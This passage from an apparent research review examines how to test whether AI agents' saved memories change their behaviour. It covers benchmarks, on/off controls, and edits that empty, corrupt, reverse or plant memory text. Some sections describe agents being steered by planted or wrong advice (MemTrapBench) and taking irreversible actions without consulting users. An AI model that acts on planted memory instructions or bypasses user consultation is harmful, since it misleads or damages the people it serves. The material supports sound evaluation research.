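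Xue and colleagues have the agent do each evaluation episode twice, once with access to what it saved and once without, keeping the prompt, tools, grader and random seed the same. They also run "cold" episodes, before the agent has anything to learn, but don't use them as the baseline because their tasks are different and may be easier or harder. In other control episodes, they remove the earlier information, add distractors, or give the agent outdated notes and the wrong skills. They count a gain as evidence of learning only if it exceeds what these controls can explain.

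Scores run from 0 to 1. Completing the task makes up 80 per cent of the score and recovering from tool errors 20 per cent, while a safety violation reduces the whole score to zero. With Hermes, an open-source agent framework, all seven models gained from memory on average over three runs:

| Model | Off | On | Memory gain | Procedural gain | Information gain | Update gain | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
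| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

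Across the models, the gain averages about 0.30 for remembered facts and 0.26 for corrections, but only 0.10 for procedures and 0.08 for information gathering. So an agent that reliably applies a saved preference may gain little from a saved procedure.

The effect of memory also depends on the framework. Xue and colleagues kept MiniMax-M2.7 as the model and compared four existing frameworks. Hermes and nanobot each scored 0.13 higher with memory than without, and ZeroClaw scored 0.12 higher. Agent-Zero scored 0.08 lower, mostly because its score on remembered facts fell by 0.27.

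Hermes and nanobot had the same overall gain, but Hermes improved on all four abilities, while nanobot gained 0.37 on updates, 0.13 on information gathering and only 0.06 on remembered facts, and lost 0.06 on procedures. Unlike Hermes's logs, nanobot's showed no consistent pattern of saving something and later reading it back. An agent can do better with memory switched on without using the lesson it was supposed to save, for example by finding the answer in an old session history. The improvement may be good enough for the user, but it is weak evidence that the lesson-saving feature works.

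To check for this, Xue and colleagues specify in advance what the agent should save in each scenario, where it should save it, and what kind of lookup should follow. They then compare the logs with this expected path and average five components:

path score = (W + R + U + H + (1 − P)) / 5

W measures whether the agent saved the right thing, R measures whether it gave correct answers after the expected kind of lookup, and U measures whether it handled updates correctly. H compares its scores on more distant tasks with its scores on closely related ones, and P is the share of saved entries that were irrelevant. Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57. Among the seven models on Hermes, GPT-5.4 had the highest path score, 0.80, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest.

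The path score helps identify runs to inspect, but it does not independently confirm the gain. R and U include the correctness of the agent's answers, and H is a ratio of task scores, so an agent that does well for any reason tends to get a higher path score. An agent can also lose credit for saving a procedure as an ordinary note when the benchmark calls for a skill file, even if the note works. Xue and colleagues therefore describe the on/off design as a strong control but not causal proof, and say the path score does not establish that the saved item was necessary.

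Attempts to improve Hermes show another problem with relying on the gain alone, which is that it can rise while the agent gets worse. One change blocked the agent from answering until it had searched its memory, and the overall gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17. But the score with memory on fell from 0.66 to 0.55, so the score with memory off fell even further, from about 0.53 to 0.38. Crashed runs count as zero and may account for some of the drop. A version with five changes, Hermes+, kept the memory-on score at 0.66 and had a gain of 0.15, but that increase in the gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

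The tasks are also limited as evidence about everyday use because they are all synthetic. AI agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and their graders. Both models are among the seven tested, and GPT-5.4 has the largest gain. Three of the researchers ran and checked the tasks, but new tasks written by people or other models would show whether GPT-5.4 still gains the most.

### Memory systems against the full history: Continual Learning Bench

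A gain over no memory does not show that an elaborate memory system is worth having, because keeping the whole history in context might work as well. Asawa and colleagues compared these options in six task streams: software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, disease-outbreak forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each stream has a hidden structure that a model could not have learned in training but can discover as it works.

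In the database stream, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent must use what it has learned and discard what is no longer true.

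For every question, Asawa and colleagues subtract the reward that the same system earns without any history. They then divide the average difference by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (reward with history − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

A system whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalised gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. The table compares full history with three memory systems. The notepad holds notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

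| Model | Method | Normalised gain, % (95% interval) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |
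| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |

No memory system reliably beat full history. Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is true of most of these pairs but not all. Mem0 matched full history with GPT-5.4 at the same cost, and the notepad did slightly better than full history with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the intervals overlap. ACE had the worst result for its price, with less than half the gain of full history at more than three times the cost.

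The streams are also short enough to favour full history. They contain tens of problems, while a personal assistant may accumulate months of sessions that cannot fit in one context window. The result supports including full history as a control wherever it fits, but is less informative about agents whose history no longer fits.

Gains varied greatly between the six streams, so an average would be a poor guide to any one of them. The best system overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history, learned most clearly in sales forecasting and spectrum monitoring, and showed little learning in outbreak forecasting, software engineering and poker. Experts had judged that the outbreak stream contained something to learn, but the agents followed misleading correlations.

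### An agent and its wiped copy: Continual-ARC

Continual-ARC tests whether an agent remembers a rule when it returns in a new problem. It uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out from examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. The main stream has 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule appears eight times, often after a long gap and always with a different grid, so the agent can solve the puzzle by reusing the rule but not by repeating an earlier answer.

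An agent can ask for up to eight examples per puzzle and submit up to eight wrong answers, at a cost of one point each. Failing the puzzle costs the full 16 points. The control is the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle, and the saving from memory is

S = (cost with wiped memory − cost with memory) / cost with wiped memory

If the wiped copy spends four points per puzzle and the agent with memory spends three, S is 0.25. Lenton and colleagues measured this saving on new puzzles that used the 25 familiar rules:

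| What carries over between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| The agent's own notes, with detailed guidance | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Earlier examples, replayed automatically | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| A program for each rule, run automatically | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Over three runs, GLM-5.3 Flash's own notes saved 0.25 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.33), so its memory helped. Replaying old examples (third row) saved more than the notes either model wrote unaided, even though it requires no judgement about what to store. The detailed guidance was to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. GLM-5.3 Flash could do this well once told to, but Qwen3.5-9B could not.

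The logs show that GLM-5.3 Flash was usually not shown the rule it needed, which explains much of its modest result. It had written a rule for every puzzle type, but prime-agent, the framework it was running in, showed it only six stored entries at a time and chose them without information about which puzzle was next. The right rule was among them on 40 of 154 returns (26 per cent). If the other notes had no effect, even a rule that cut the cost of those returns to zero would have saved only about a quarter of the cost, so the rules may have worked very well whenever the model was shown them.

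Lenton and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna in three frameworks, and in none of them did memory produce a measurable saving with the default instructions. The reasons differed:

- In prime-agent, notes survived only if the agent marked them as global, which it never did.
- In hermes-agent, saved skills loaded every time, but they contained general advice that made no difference to the cost.
- In openclaw, the system never moved any notes into long-term memory.

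Asking the agents to save anything useful after each puzzle raised the saving to 0.42 in prime-agent but had no clear effect in the other two. With the detailed guidance, the saving was between 0.62 and 0.72 in all three. The agents were therefore able to use memory, despite the default result.

Continual-ARC also shows why the control must run inside the same framework. With its memory wiped, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a plain loop without the framework's tools. Anyone comparing the full agent with the plain loop would have blamed memory for difficulties that came from the framework.

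On those unfamiliar puzzles, no method based on notes or saved programs produced a measurable saving. Training Qwen3.5-9B's weights to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash saved 0.29, although part of that came from learning to operate the framework. Memory that helps when a rule returns may not help with new problems, so a test should include both kinds of task.

### Anthropic's comparisons across tasks and models

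Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how Claude models write, use and reorganise memory. The details here come from accounts of it by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), and by Lorica, in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (2026).

One experiment used a database task from Continual Learning Bench. Claude started each question in a fresh session with only a memory directory carried over. After answering, it learned the correct answer and could write a note. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both improved markedly when told only that the directory was available. When Anthropic also told them to record only failures, both lost most of that gain. Useful notes on this task included answers and rules that Claude had checked, which a log of failures may leave out.

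The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same as Opus 5 when all three had memory, but slightly higher than Opus 5 when none did, so they gained a little less from memory.

Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, whereas Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read the notes first and test its theories about past errors. Lorica reports that an older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 after more explicit instructions, which is consistent with that near-doubling. Testing a theory might help even without old notes, so isolating memory's effect would require a run with the same instruction and an empty directory.

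Other experiments tested a wiki, a set of linked pages that Claude wrote from a collection of documents in offline sessions, a process that Anthropic calls "dreaming". The control was Claude with a search tool but no wiki:

| Task | Search only | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| 25 questions on about 350,000 company files (Opus 5 built the wiki) | 53% of grading criteria met | 48% alone, 61% with search |
| 24 questions about company mergers, over half requiring several files | 73% | 87% |
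| Legal briefs whose key points were often in a single file | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the company files, the combination of wiki and search scored 54 per cent after Claude had spent 2 offline sessions on the wiki, about the same as search alone, and 61 per cent after 128 sessions. It also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Whether that saving justifies 128 sessions of preparation depends on how many questions people ask. On a small collection of ten documents, the wiki grew to 1.77 times the size of its sources, so it did not condense them.

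*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, cautions that the experiments use different models, data and grading, so their results cannot be merged into one ranking. Some do not compare the same agent with and without memory. In about 10,000 steps of the game *Pokémon Red*, Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files and won one badge, while Fable 5 kept nine files and a top-level index and won four. Fable 5 is a far stronger model, so we cannot tell from the badges how much its tidier memory helped.

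A separate contract task compared two versions of a wiki. In the first, several agents overwrote each other's entries in a shared table, and the resulting brief contained 41 of 57 required facts. Claude then revised the instructions for building the wiki to give each contract its own page with exact quotations, and the new brief contained all 57. The revision drew on failures at the same task, so new contracts would be a fairer test.

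### What the comparison leaves unexplained

Switching off an agent's whole memory cannot show which item changed its behaviour. Suppose the agent has 50 notes. One prevents an error in 20 out of 100 runs, and another causes a different error in 15. The agent fails five fewer runs with its memory on, so the developer keeps both notes. If the two effects were equal, the comparison would show no difference.

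The comparison also cannot separate the effect of a note's content from the effect of having a note at all. A list of past mistakes might make an agent more careful in general, even if none of the mistakes is relevant to the task. To test the effect of the content, the experimenter has to leave the notes in place and change their text. Xue and colleagues propose such a test as a next step for PAST-Bench, in which the experimenter would delete, replace or corrupt a saved item and measure how the agent's behaviour changes.

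## Changing what the memory says

A content intervention leaves a memory in place and changes its text. The agent still receives the usual heading, instructions and format, so any difference in behaviour beyond chance comes from the text. The change is safest in a frozen copy of the memory, because editing a memory that is still growing would also alter the notes the agent writes next.

### Six ways to alter a memory

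| Alteration | What a change in behaviour would show | What no change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Empty it, leaving the heading | The text contributed something that the heading did not | The agent did not need the text for these tasks |
| Shuffle the steps of a raw record | The order mattered, or the jumbled example misled the agent | The agent used individual steps, or nothing |
| Corrupt it by damaging or changing words | The damaged words mattered, or the agent believed the false ones | The surviving words were enough |
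| Swap in an irrelevant item | Relevance mattered, or the new item was a distraction | The agent was not using the original |
| Fill it with symbols | The words mattered | Any block of text would do, or none was needed |
| Reverse its advice | The agent follows the content, if its actions move towards the new advice | The agent ignored the advice, or read it and rejected it |

If changing the memory leaves the score the same, the agent may have ignored the memory or already known its content, or the score may be too coarse to register a change in behaviour. If success falls after a swap, the agent may have lost useful advice or gained a distraction. A run with an empty memory section helps separate these two explanations, because losing advice should bring the agent down to the empty-memory score, while a distraction can push it lower.

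Reversing the advice in a memory lets researchers predict which way behaviour should move. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robot control, explains why direction matters. In some cases it reports, a different memory altered a robot's path but not the choice it went on to make. Giving the robot a memory of the opposite task history, however, redirected its later behaviour towards the target in that history, even though that target was wrong for the current task.

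The kind of corruption also matters. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) tested an agent that rewrites its text memory overnight and later answers questions from it. One condition replaced some of the material with random text, and another replaced some with plausible but wrong details. Although nobody had told the model to expect corruption, after nine nights the memory exposed to random text held 112 notes marking content as corrupted, compared with one in the memory exposed to wrong details.

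Some answers appeared in several places, so the agent could still find an intact copy. When at least one intact copy remained, the agent answered 79 per cent of 57 questions correctly despite the random text, but only 40 per cent of 67 questions when other copies contained wrong details. Without corruption, it answered 75 per cent correctly. This test measured recall, but the result also matters for tests of action, because an agent can discard obvious nonsense and still depend on its memory.

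When memory holds raw records of actions and their results, a subtler edit is to change which result goes with which action. In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) swapped scores between actions, keeping every name and number in the record but giving the high scores to different actions. As a control, they moved intact pairs of actions and scores to new positions. GPT-6 Astra read 24 records and chose among four ways of sampling data. After correction for random variation between repeated calls, swapping the scores changed about 81 per cent of its choices, and moving the pairs changed none. The choices therefore depended on which scores went with which actions, not on the order of the pairs. The records were designed so that different rules for reading them would lead to different choices, so the 81 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often memory decides an agent's everyday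 actions.

### Strong reactions to raw records, weak reactions to lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (ICML 2026) has the widest set of content interventions. Zhao and colleagues emptied, shuffled or replaced raw records. They also emptied, corrupted or replaced distilled lessons, or filled them with symbols. They call an agent "faithful" to its experience if altering that experience changes its behaviour, and they measured behaviour mainly by task success.

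The tests covered four memory systems. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet supply both raw records and lessons, while ReasoningBank supplies only lessons. G-Memory supplies a team of agents with lessons, a prepared set of reference runs, and records of the team's own runs.

The 13 models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The nine environments were four sets of knowledge questions, two sets of math problems, the household tasks of ALFWorld, and the web environments WebArena and WebShop. Each memory system ran with only some of the models and environments.

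Altering raw records usually lowered success sharply, while altering lessons usually made little difference. The contrast is clear in G-Memory's results on the 134 ALFWorld tasks:

| Model | Memory | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Unaltered | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reference runs replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | Team's own records emptied | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6 |
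| GPT-5.2 | Unaltered | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Team's own records shuffled | 47.0 |

With Qwen3-235B, irrelevant reference runs cost the agents 41 tasks, and replacing every lesson with symbols cost them one.

The results for ExpeL were similar. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with its memory unaltered and between 47 and 56 with altered lessons. Altering the raw records changed its score much more. Zhao and colleagues also ran ExpeL with six Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models completed more tasks but remained insensitive to changes in the lessons, even though their lessons should also have been better, since each model writes its own in ExpeL.

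The contrast disappeared on some knowledge questions. On GPQA-Diamond and the engineering part of MMLU-Pro, agents reacted about equally to both kinds of alteration. On two other question sets, neither kind had much effect. With ExpeL's memory, Qwen3-32B scored 62 on the first set when the memory was unaltered and 63 to 65 across all the alterations. On the second, it scored 48 unaltered and 43 to 47 altered.

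### Why meaningless text can do as well as a lesson

Raw records might overshadow the lessons in ExpeL, but this can't happen in ReasoningBank, which has no raw records. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success in all four parts of WebArena that Zhao and colleagues tested: shopping, site administration, a forum and maps. Yet corrupting the lessons, swapping in irrelevant ones or replacing them with symbols made little difference, and sometimes raised success slightly. Changing the content of the lessons also had little effect with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Pro.

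One possible explanation is that the heading and the block of text help by themselves, perhaps by prompting the model to plan or check its work. Similarly, Dynamic Cheatsheet's instructions raised GPT-4o's score on Game of 24 even when the cheatsheet was empty.

Chance could also account for part of the pattern. Ouyang and colleagues measured a total gain from ReasoningBank of only 8.3 percentage points on WebArena with the same model. The four parts that Zhao and colleagues used have between 106 and 187 tasks each, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 to 10 points in each part, roughly as large as the whole gain. The drop after removing the lessons is more credible because it occurred in all four parts. But if meaningless text had kept only half of the benefit, these tests could easily have missed the loss.

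### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues trace the weak reaction to the lessons, the models and the tasks.

Many lessons are too vague to determine an action. One printed example advises the agent to refine its search when the results are unrelated, which a capable model would probably do anyway.

The models may also favour what is happening in the current task over what they retrieved. To test this, the researchers used a method that they call Integrated Gradients. It estimates how much each part of the prompt affects the output:

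influence of a part ≈ attention to that part × sensitivity of the output to that attention

Attention is the weight the model gives to earlier text as it produces each new word. The sensitivity, or gradient, measures how much a slight change in that weight would change the fit between the model and its output. A part of the prompt scores low if either its attention or its sensitivity is small.

The researchers divided ExpeL's prompts into the system instruction, the lessons, the raw records and the current task so far. In every size of Qwen3 model they analysed, the lessons had low influence throughout the network, the raw records had a moderate and steady influence, and the current task dominated the later layers. Corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant ones barely changed this pattern.

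This evidence is weaker than evidence from an intervention. The prompts were too long for the full calculation to be practical, so the researchers approximated it using the gradients of individual tokens. They scored only the prompt just before the agent's final action. A lesson that changed the agent's first search may no longer have any influence by then, and its earlier effect would be counted as part of the current task. The score is also an average over tokens, so many unimportant words can hide the influence of one decisive phrase. When the researchers emptied the lesson section, its measured influence in the early layers went up, which suggests that the score reflects a section's position and formatting as well as its meaning.

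The third proposed cause is that some tasks do not need memory. If a model already knows the facts behind a question, even a perfect lesson adds nothing.

### Do the results show that agents ignore lessons?

The alterations to lessons were mild. In the paper's example of corruption, error tags replace a few words in two lessons, but the lessons still include the instruction to look up the exact name to verify someone's identity. The appendix also describes stronger edits, such as inverting causes and replacing verbs, but the example contains none. The irrelevant lessons are harmless remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." An agent that would have searched sensibly anyway has no reason to behave differently with either kind of lesson.

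The changes to raw records were more drastic than the changes to lessons. In the printed example of an irrelevant record, the question is about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". The shuffled example puts the final answer before the searches. An agent that imitates either example will do worse. Raw records in ExpeL also show the agent how to format a valid action, and emptying them removes those examples. Some of the difference in effect between raw records and lessons may therefore come from the stronger edits.

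Success rates can also stay the same while actions change, because good and bad effects cancel out or the agent recovers from a bad start. Xu, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 programming bugs, each with 12 candidate patches and a short record of earlier patches and their test results. Swapping those results changed the first patch the model tried in 60 per cent of runs, but its final submission in only 17 per cent. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.00 to 0.875, so the final score alone would not have revealed most of the changed decisions.

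The paper's error analysis is evidence that lessons influence the agent's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues examined WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups: the lessons distracted the agent from its goal, the agent relied on wrong assumptions about the site, or it jumped to a conclusion. Distraction accounted for 62 to 79 per cent of these failures with Qwen3-32B, depending on the part of WebArena, and 19 to 45 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

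In one case, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. Without lessons, the agent opened the order's details and correctly reported $365.42. With lessons, it cited a lesson against opening the details when the total was visible, skipped that step, and reported $2,126.32 for a different order. The researchers selected these cases because the outcomes differed, and some would differ by chance, but here the agent's change in behaviour matched the lesson it cited.

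On these tasks, replacing typical lessons with blank or meaningless text seldom changed the success rate by a measurable amount. This is useful to anyone paying a model to write such lessons, but it does not show that agents ignore lessons. It also leaves open how an agent would respond to a specific lesson that conflicts with what it would otherwise do.

### When agents copy similar past work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied raw records in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* and found that agents given a similar past task tend to produce an output similar to the recorded one, including its errors. They call this "experience-following". The study appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, but the figures here come from its 2025 preprint.

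Xiong and colleagues used three agents, mainly with GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about electronic health records. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four past examples for each.
- AgentDriver predicts a short path for a self-driving car. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one example.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks from network data. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three examples.

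Each agent began with a small store of past tasks and outputs, then worked through its task stream under four policies for adding to it. "Fixed" added nothing, "add all" stored every result, "coarse" stored what a model judged good, and "strict" stored only outputs that matched the correct answer closely enough. The table gives the percentage of tasks done correctly:

| Policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
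|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add all | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Coarse | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Strict | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made two of the three agents perform worse than adding nothing, while strict selection improved all three. Strict selection depends on knowing the correct answers, so a deployed agent would need reliable feedback to match it.

To measure copying, Xiong and colleagues compared each task with the tasks the agent retrieved, and the new output with the stored output. For EHRAgent, they used a tool that detects plagiarised code. The outputs were more similar when the tasks were more similar, and the same pattern appeared in further tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

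That correlation does not show that the memory caused the similarity. Two similar questions about health records often need similar code, and a model with no memory might write similar code for both. The preprint's appendix also describes the measure for AgentDriver as the similarity between the predicted path and the correct path, which would measure accuracy, not copying. If that description is right, the correlation is evidence of copying only for the other two agents.

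Two further tests with AgentDriver give stronger evidence because they changed the content of the records. Neither depends on a similarity score. In one, the agent retrieved the same past tasks, but with the correct paths in place of the paths it had predicted, and it immediately did better. With the add-all and coarse policies, the gap between using correct and predicted paths widened as the stream went on, which fits the explanation that the agent copied errors, stored its new outputs and then copied those. In the other, the researchers added random noise to the paths in a fixed memory, and performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

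### How far both findings can hold

In both studies, agents did worse when the raw records of past runs contained errors or nonsense. Xiong and colleagues did not test distilled lessons, so their results do not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents reacted weakly to changes in such lessons.

One reason to expect raw records to have more influence is that a past solution to a nearly identical task contains an output the agent can copy with small changes. With a general lesson, the agent must work out whether it applies and what to do about it. If this is right, similarity and specificity matter more than whether the memory is a full record or a short rule, and a lesson that names an exact action should also have a strong effect.

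Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested short, specific advice of this kind. They wrote a helpful passage and a plausible but wrong one for each web task, in the same format and of similar length. As a control, they used advice for a different task on the same website. On the 231 tasks of MemTrapBench, a benchmark they built with a tempting wrong path in every task, the success rates changed as follows:

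| Model | No memory, % | Helpful advice, points | Wrong advice, points | Unrelated advice, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8 | +25.5 | −9.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5 | +30.7 | −21.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | +29.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9 | +29.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 |

The unrelated advice had little effect, so the large changes came from what the advice said. Wrong advice reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 79 per cent of its starting value, and the other models' by between 88 and 94 per cent. Chen and colleagues emphasise that stronger models lose more percentage points to wrong advice, but a model that starts with a success rate of 10.8 per cent can lose at most 10.8 points.

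Moving the advice from the system prompt to the bottom of each page description changed the damage by at most half a point in the three open models. A warning to verify before acting made Qwen3.5-27B less likely to follow advice of any kind, which reduced the damage by 17.2 points but also reduced the gain from helpful advice by 11 points.

Chen and colleagues also used a judge model to score the agents' first action on 77 WebArena tasks. It scored the agents as following the wrong advice in 63 to 72 per cent of cases. These rates are not memory effects as defined earlier, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often the agents would have taken those actions anyway. They chose the 77 tasks because memory changed the outcome for at least one of two Qwen models, so the effects on these tasks are larger than on a random sample.

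Those tasks do show how an average can hide a strong effect. Wrong advice lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success on them by 20.8 points. If it had no effect on the other 607 tasks in the full set, the average over all 684 would fall by only 2.3 points. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents automatically written advice on all 684 tasks, the average change was small, at −1.9 points for Qwen3.5-9B and +1.7 for Qwen3.5-27B.

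A distilled lesson can also repeatedly mislead an agent in tasks that weren't designed to test for this. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no code repository had more than a given number of stars. The agent retrieved the lesson in three related tasks where such repositories existed, answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. After the developers changed how the system wrote lessons, the new lesson was to sort the repositories and check their stars, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Other parts of the system had also changed, so the new lesson may not explain all of the improvement.

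Training may increase how much an agent depends on its own notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained an agent to use memory files during tasks too long for one context window. It copied runs when the context was cleared, then continued the copies with intact files, blank files or files from another task of similar length. On average across four environments, blank files lowered success by 14.1 points and files from another task lowered it by 11.5. The intact files held unfinished work from the same task, so an agent would need them more than it would need a general lesson from an earlier session.

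### A recommended set of interventions

Three altered memories are enough for a first test of whether an agent acts on a lesson: reversed advice, a placebo memory and a planted memory. The agent should receive each one in the same place and format as the real lesson. The lesson about running a setup script before the tests can serve as an example:

| Memory | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Real lesson | "Run the setup script before the tests." | Measures what the lesson does |
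| Reversed advice | "Run the tests straight away. The setup script is for releases." | Tests whether behaviour follows the content |
| Placebo memory | "The project logo is dark green with a thin white border." | Controls for having any memory at all |
| Planted memory | "Save the test output to a file called heron.txt." | Checks that the test can detect an effect |

Reversed advice should recommend a believable alternative. Adding "do not" to the original leaves nearly all its words in place, and the agent may respond to the words and miss the negation. This condition should also run in a sandbox, because the agent may do what the advice says.

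A placebo should not share wording with the action that the experiment scores. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested whether small models repeat a tool call after seeing it fail, using a different failed call as the placebo. The two calls shared most of their wording, so the placebo probably also made the scored call more likely, and the comparison understated the effect.

A planted memory should contain an instruction to do something harmless and easy that the agent would almost never do unprompted. Creating heron.txt is a good choice because it is easy to check whether the file exists afterwards. If the file rarely appears, the memory may not be reaching the model, or the model may be disregarding everything in that part of the prompt, so a finding that the real lesson had no effect cannot be trusted. The instruction should also look ordinary, because the model could mistake it for an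 attack and delete it, as a model did with a rule in Letta's case.

The score should measure the specific action that the lesson concerns. In the example, the command log records whether the setup script ran before the first test command, so no judge model is needed. *The Memory Trap* (2026) scores risky behaviour this way, measuring how often an agent takes an irreversible action without first consulting the user or checking for problems. Task success is still worth recording separately, since following a lesson may not help.

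Comparing both the real lesson and the reversed advice with the placebo gives four main patterns:

| Real lesson | Reversed advice | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| More setup | Less setup | The agent follows what the memory says |
| More setup | No change | The agent uses the lesson but rejects the bad advice, or already skips setup so often that the rate cannot fall much |
| No change | Less setup | The agent already runs setup without the lesson, but a wrong memory can mislead it |
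| No change | No change | The test found no effect of the content, provided that the planted memory worked |

In the third pattern, reversing the advice reveals the memory's influence on the agent. Emptying the memory or filling it with symbols would suggest that the agent ignores it, because the agent still runs the setup script.

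## A worked experiment: one lesson and the next decision

A sound decision can fail by chance. A tool with a 90 per cent success rate, for example, still fails in about one run in ten. If an agent's memory system writes a lesson after every failure, it may store advice to switch to a worse tool. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such lessons lead an agent to make worse choices in its next session.

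People make a related mistake called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked people to rate decisions that others had made under uncertainty. The participants had all the information available to the decision maker, as well as the outcome, and they rated the same decision more favourably when it had ended well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated one of the experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20.

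### Tasks with a known right answer

Nakayashiki generated 256 synthetic "worlds". Each is a recurring job, such as exporting data or sending invoices, with two tools that do the same thing at the same cost. Each world includes a log of the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80 to 93 per cent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 per cent. In one sample world, the tool export_via_ellery succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and export_via_zanric in 145 of 240.

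These records make one choice clearly right. One more failure would lower Ellery's record only to 202 of 241, still 84 per cent. The generator kept only worlds in which the estimated gap between the tools would be at least 10 points after one more failure of the better tool and one more success of the worse one. The tools have invented names, so a model cannot favour one it knows from training. The better tool comes first in half of the worlds, which cancels out any preference for the first option.

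Each world has four scripted earlier runs, in which an agent picks the better or the worse tool and the run succeeds or fails. Nakayashiki assigned the outcomes because real failures are more common after bad decisions and on hard tasks, so lessons from real failures would differ from lessons from real successes for many reasons besides the outcome. Here, two runs with the same decision differ only in how they end. The failures are temporary errors, such as a server being briefly unavailable, and give no sign of a lasting fault.

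The model under test then used ReasoningBank's instructions to write a lesson from each run. The instructions differ for successes and failures. For failures, the model had to work out why the run failed and how to prevent a repeat. Nakayashiki adapted two phrases in the instructions, one of them so that the lessons could name the tools.

### What the next session receives

A fresh session of the same model chooses the tool for the next run. Its context contains the full log, the previous run's result and one memory item. Because the log and result are included, the lesson adds no new observation. If they were left out, the lesson might be the only evidence of the failure, and switching tools could be a sensible response to that evidence.

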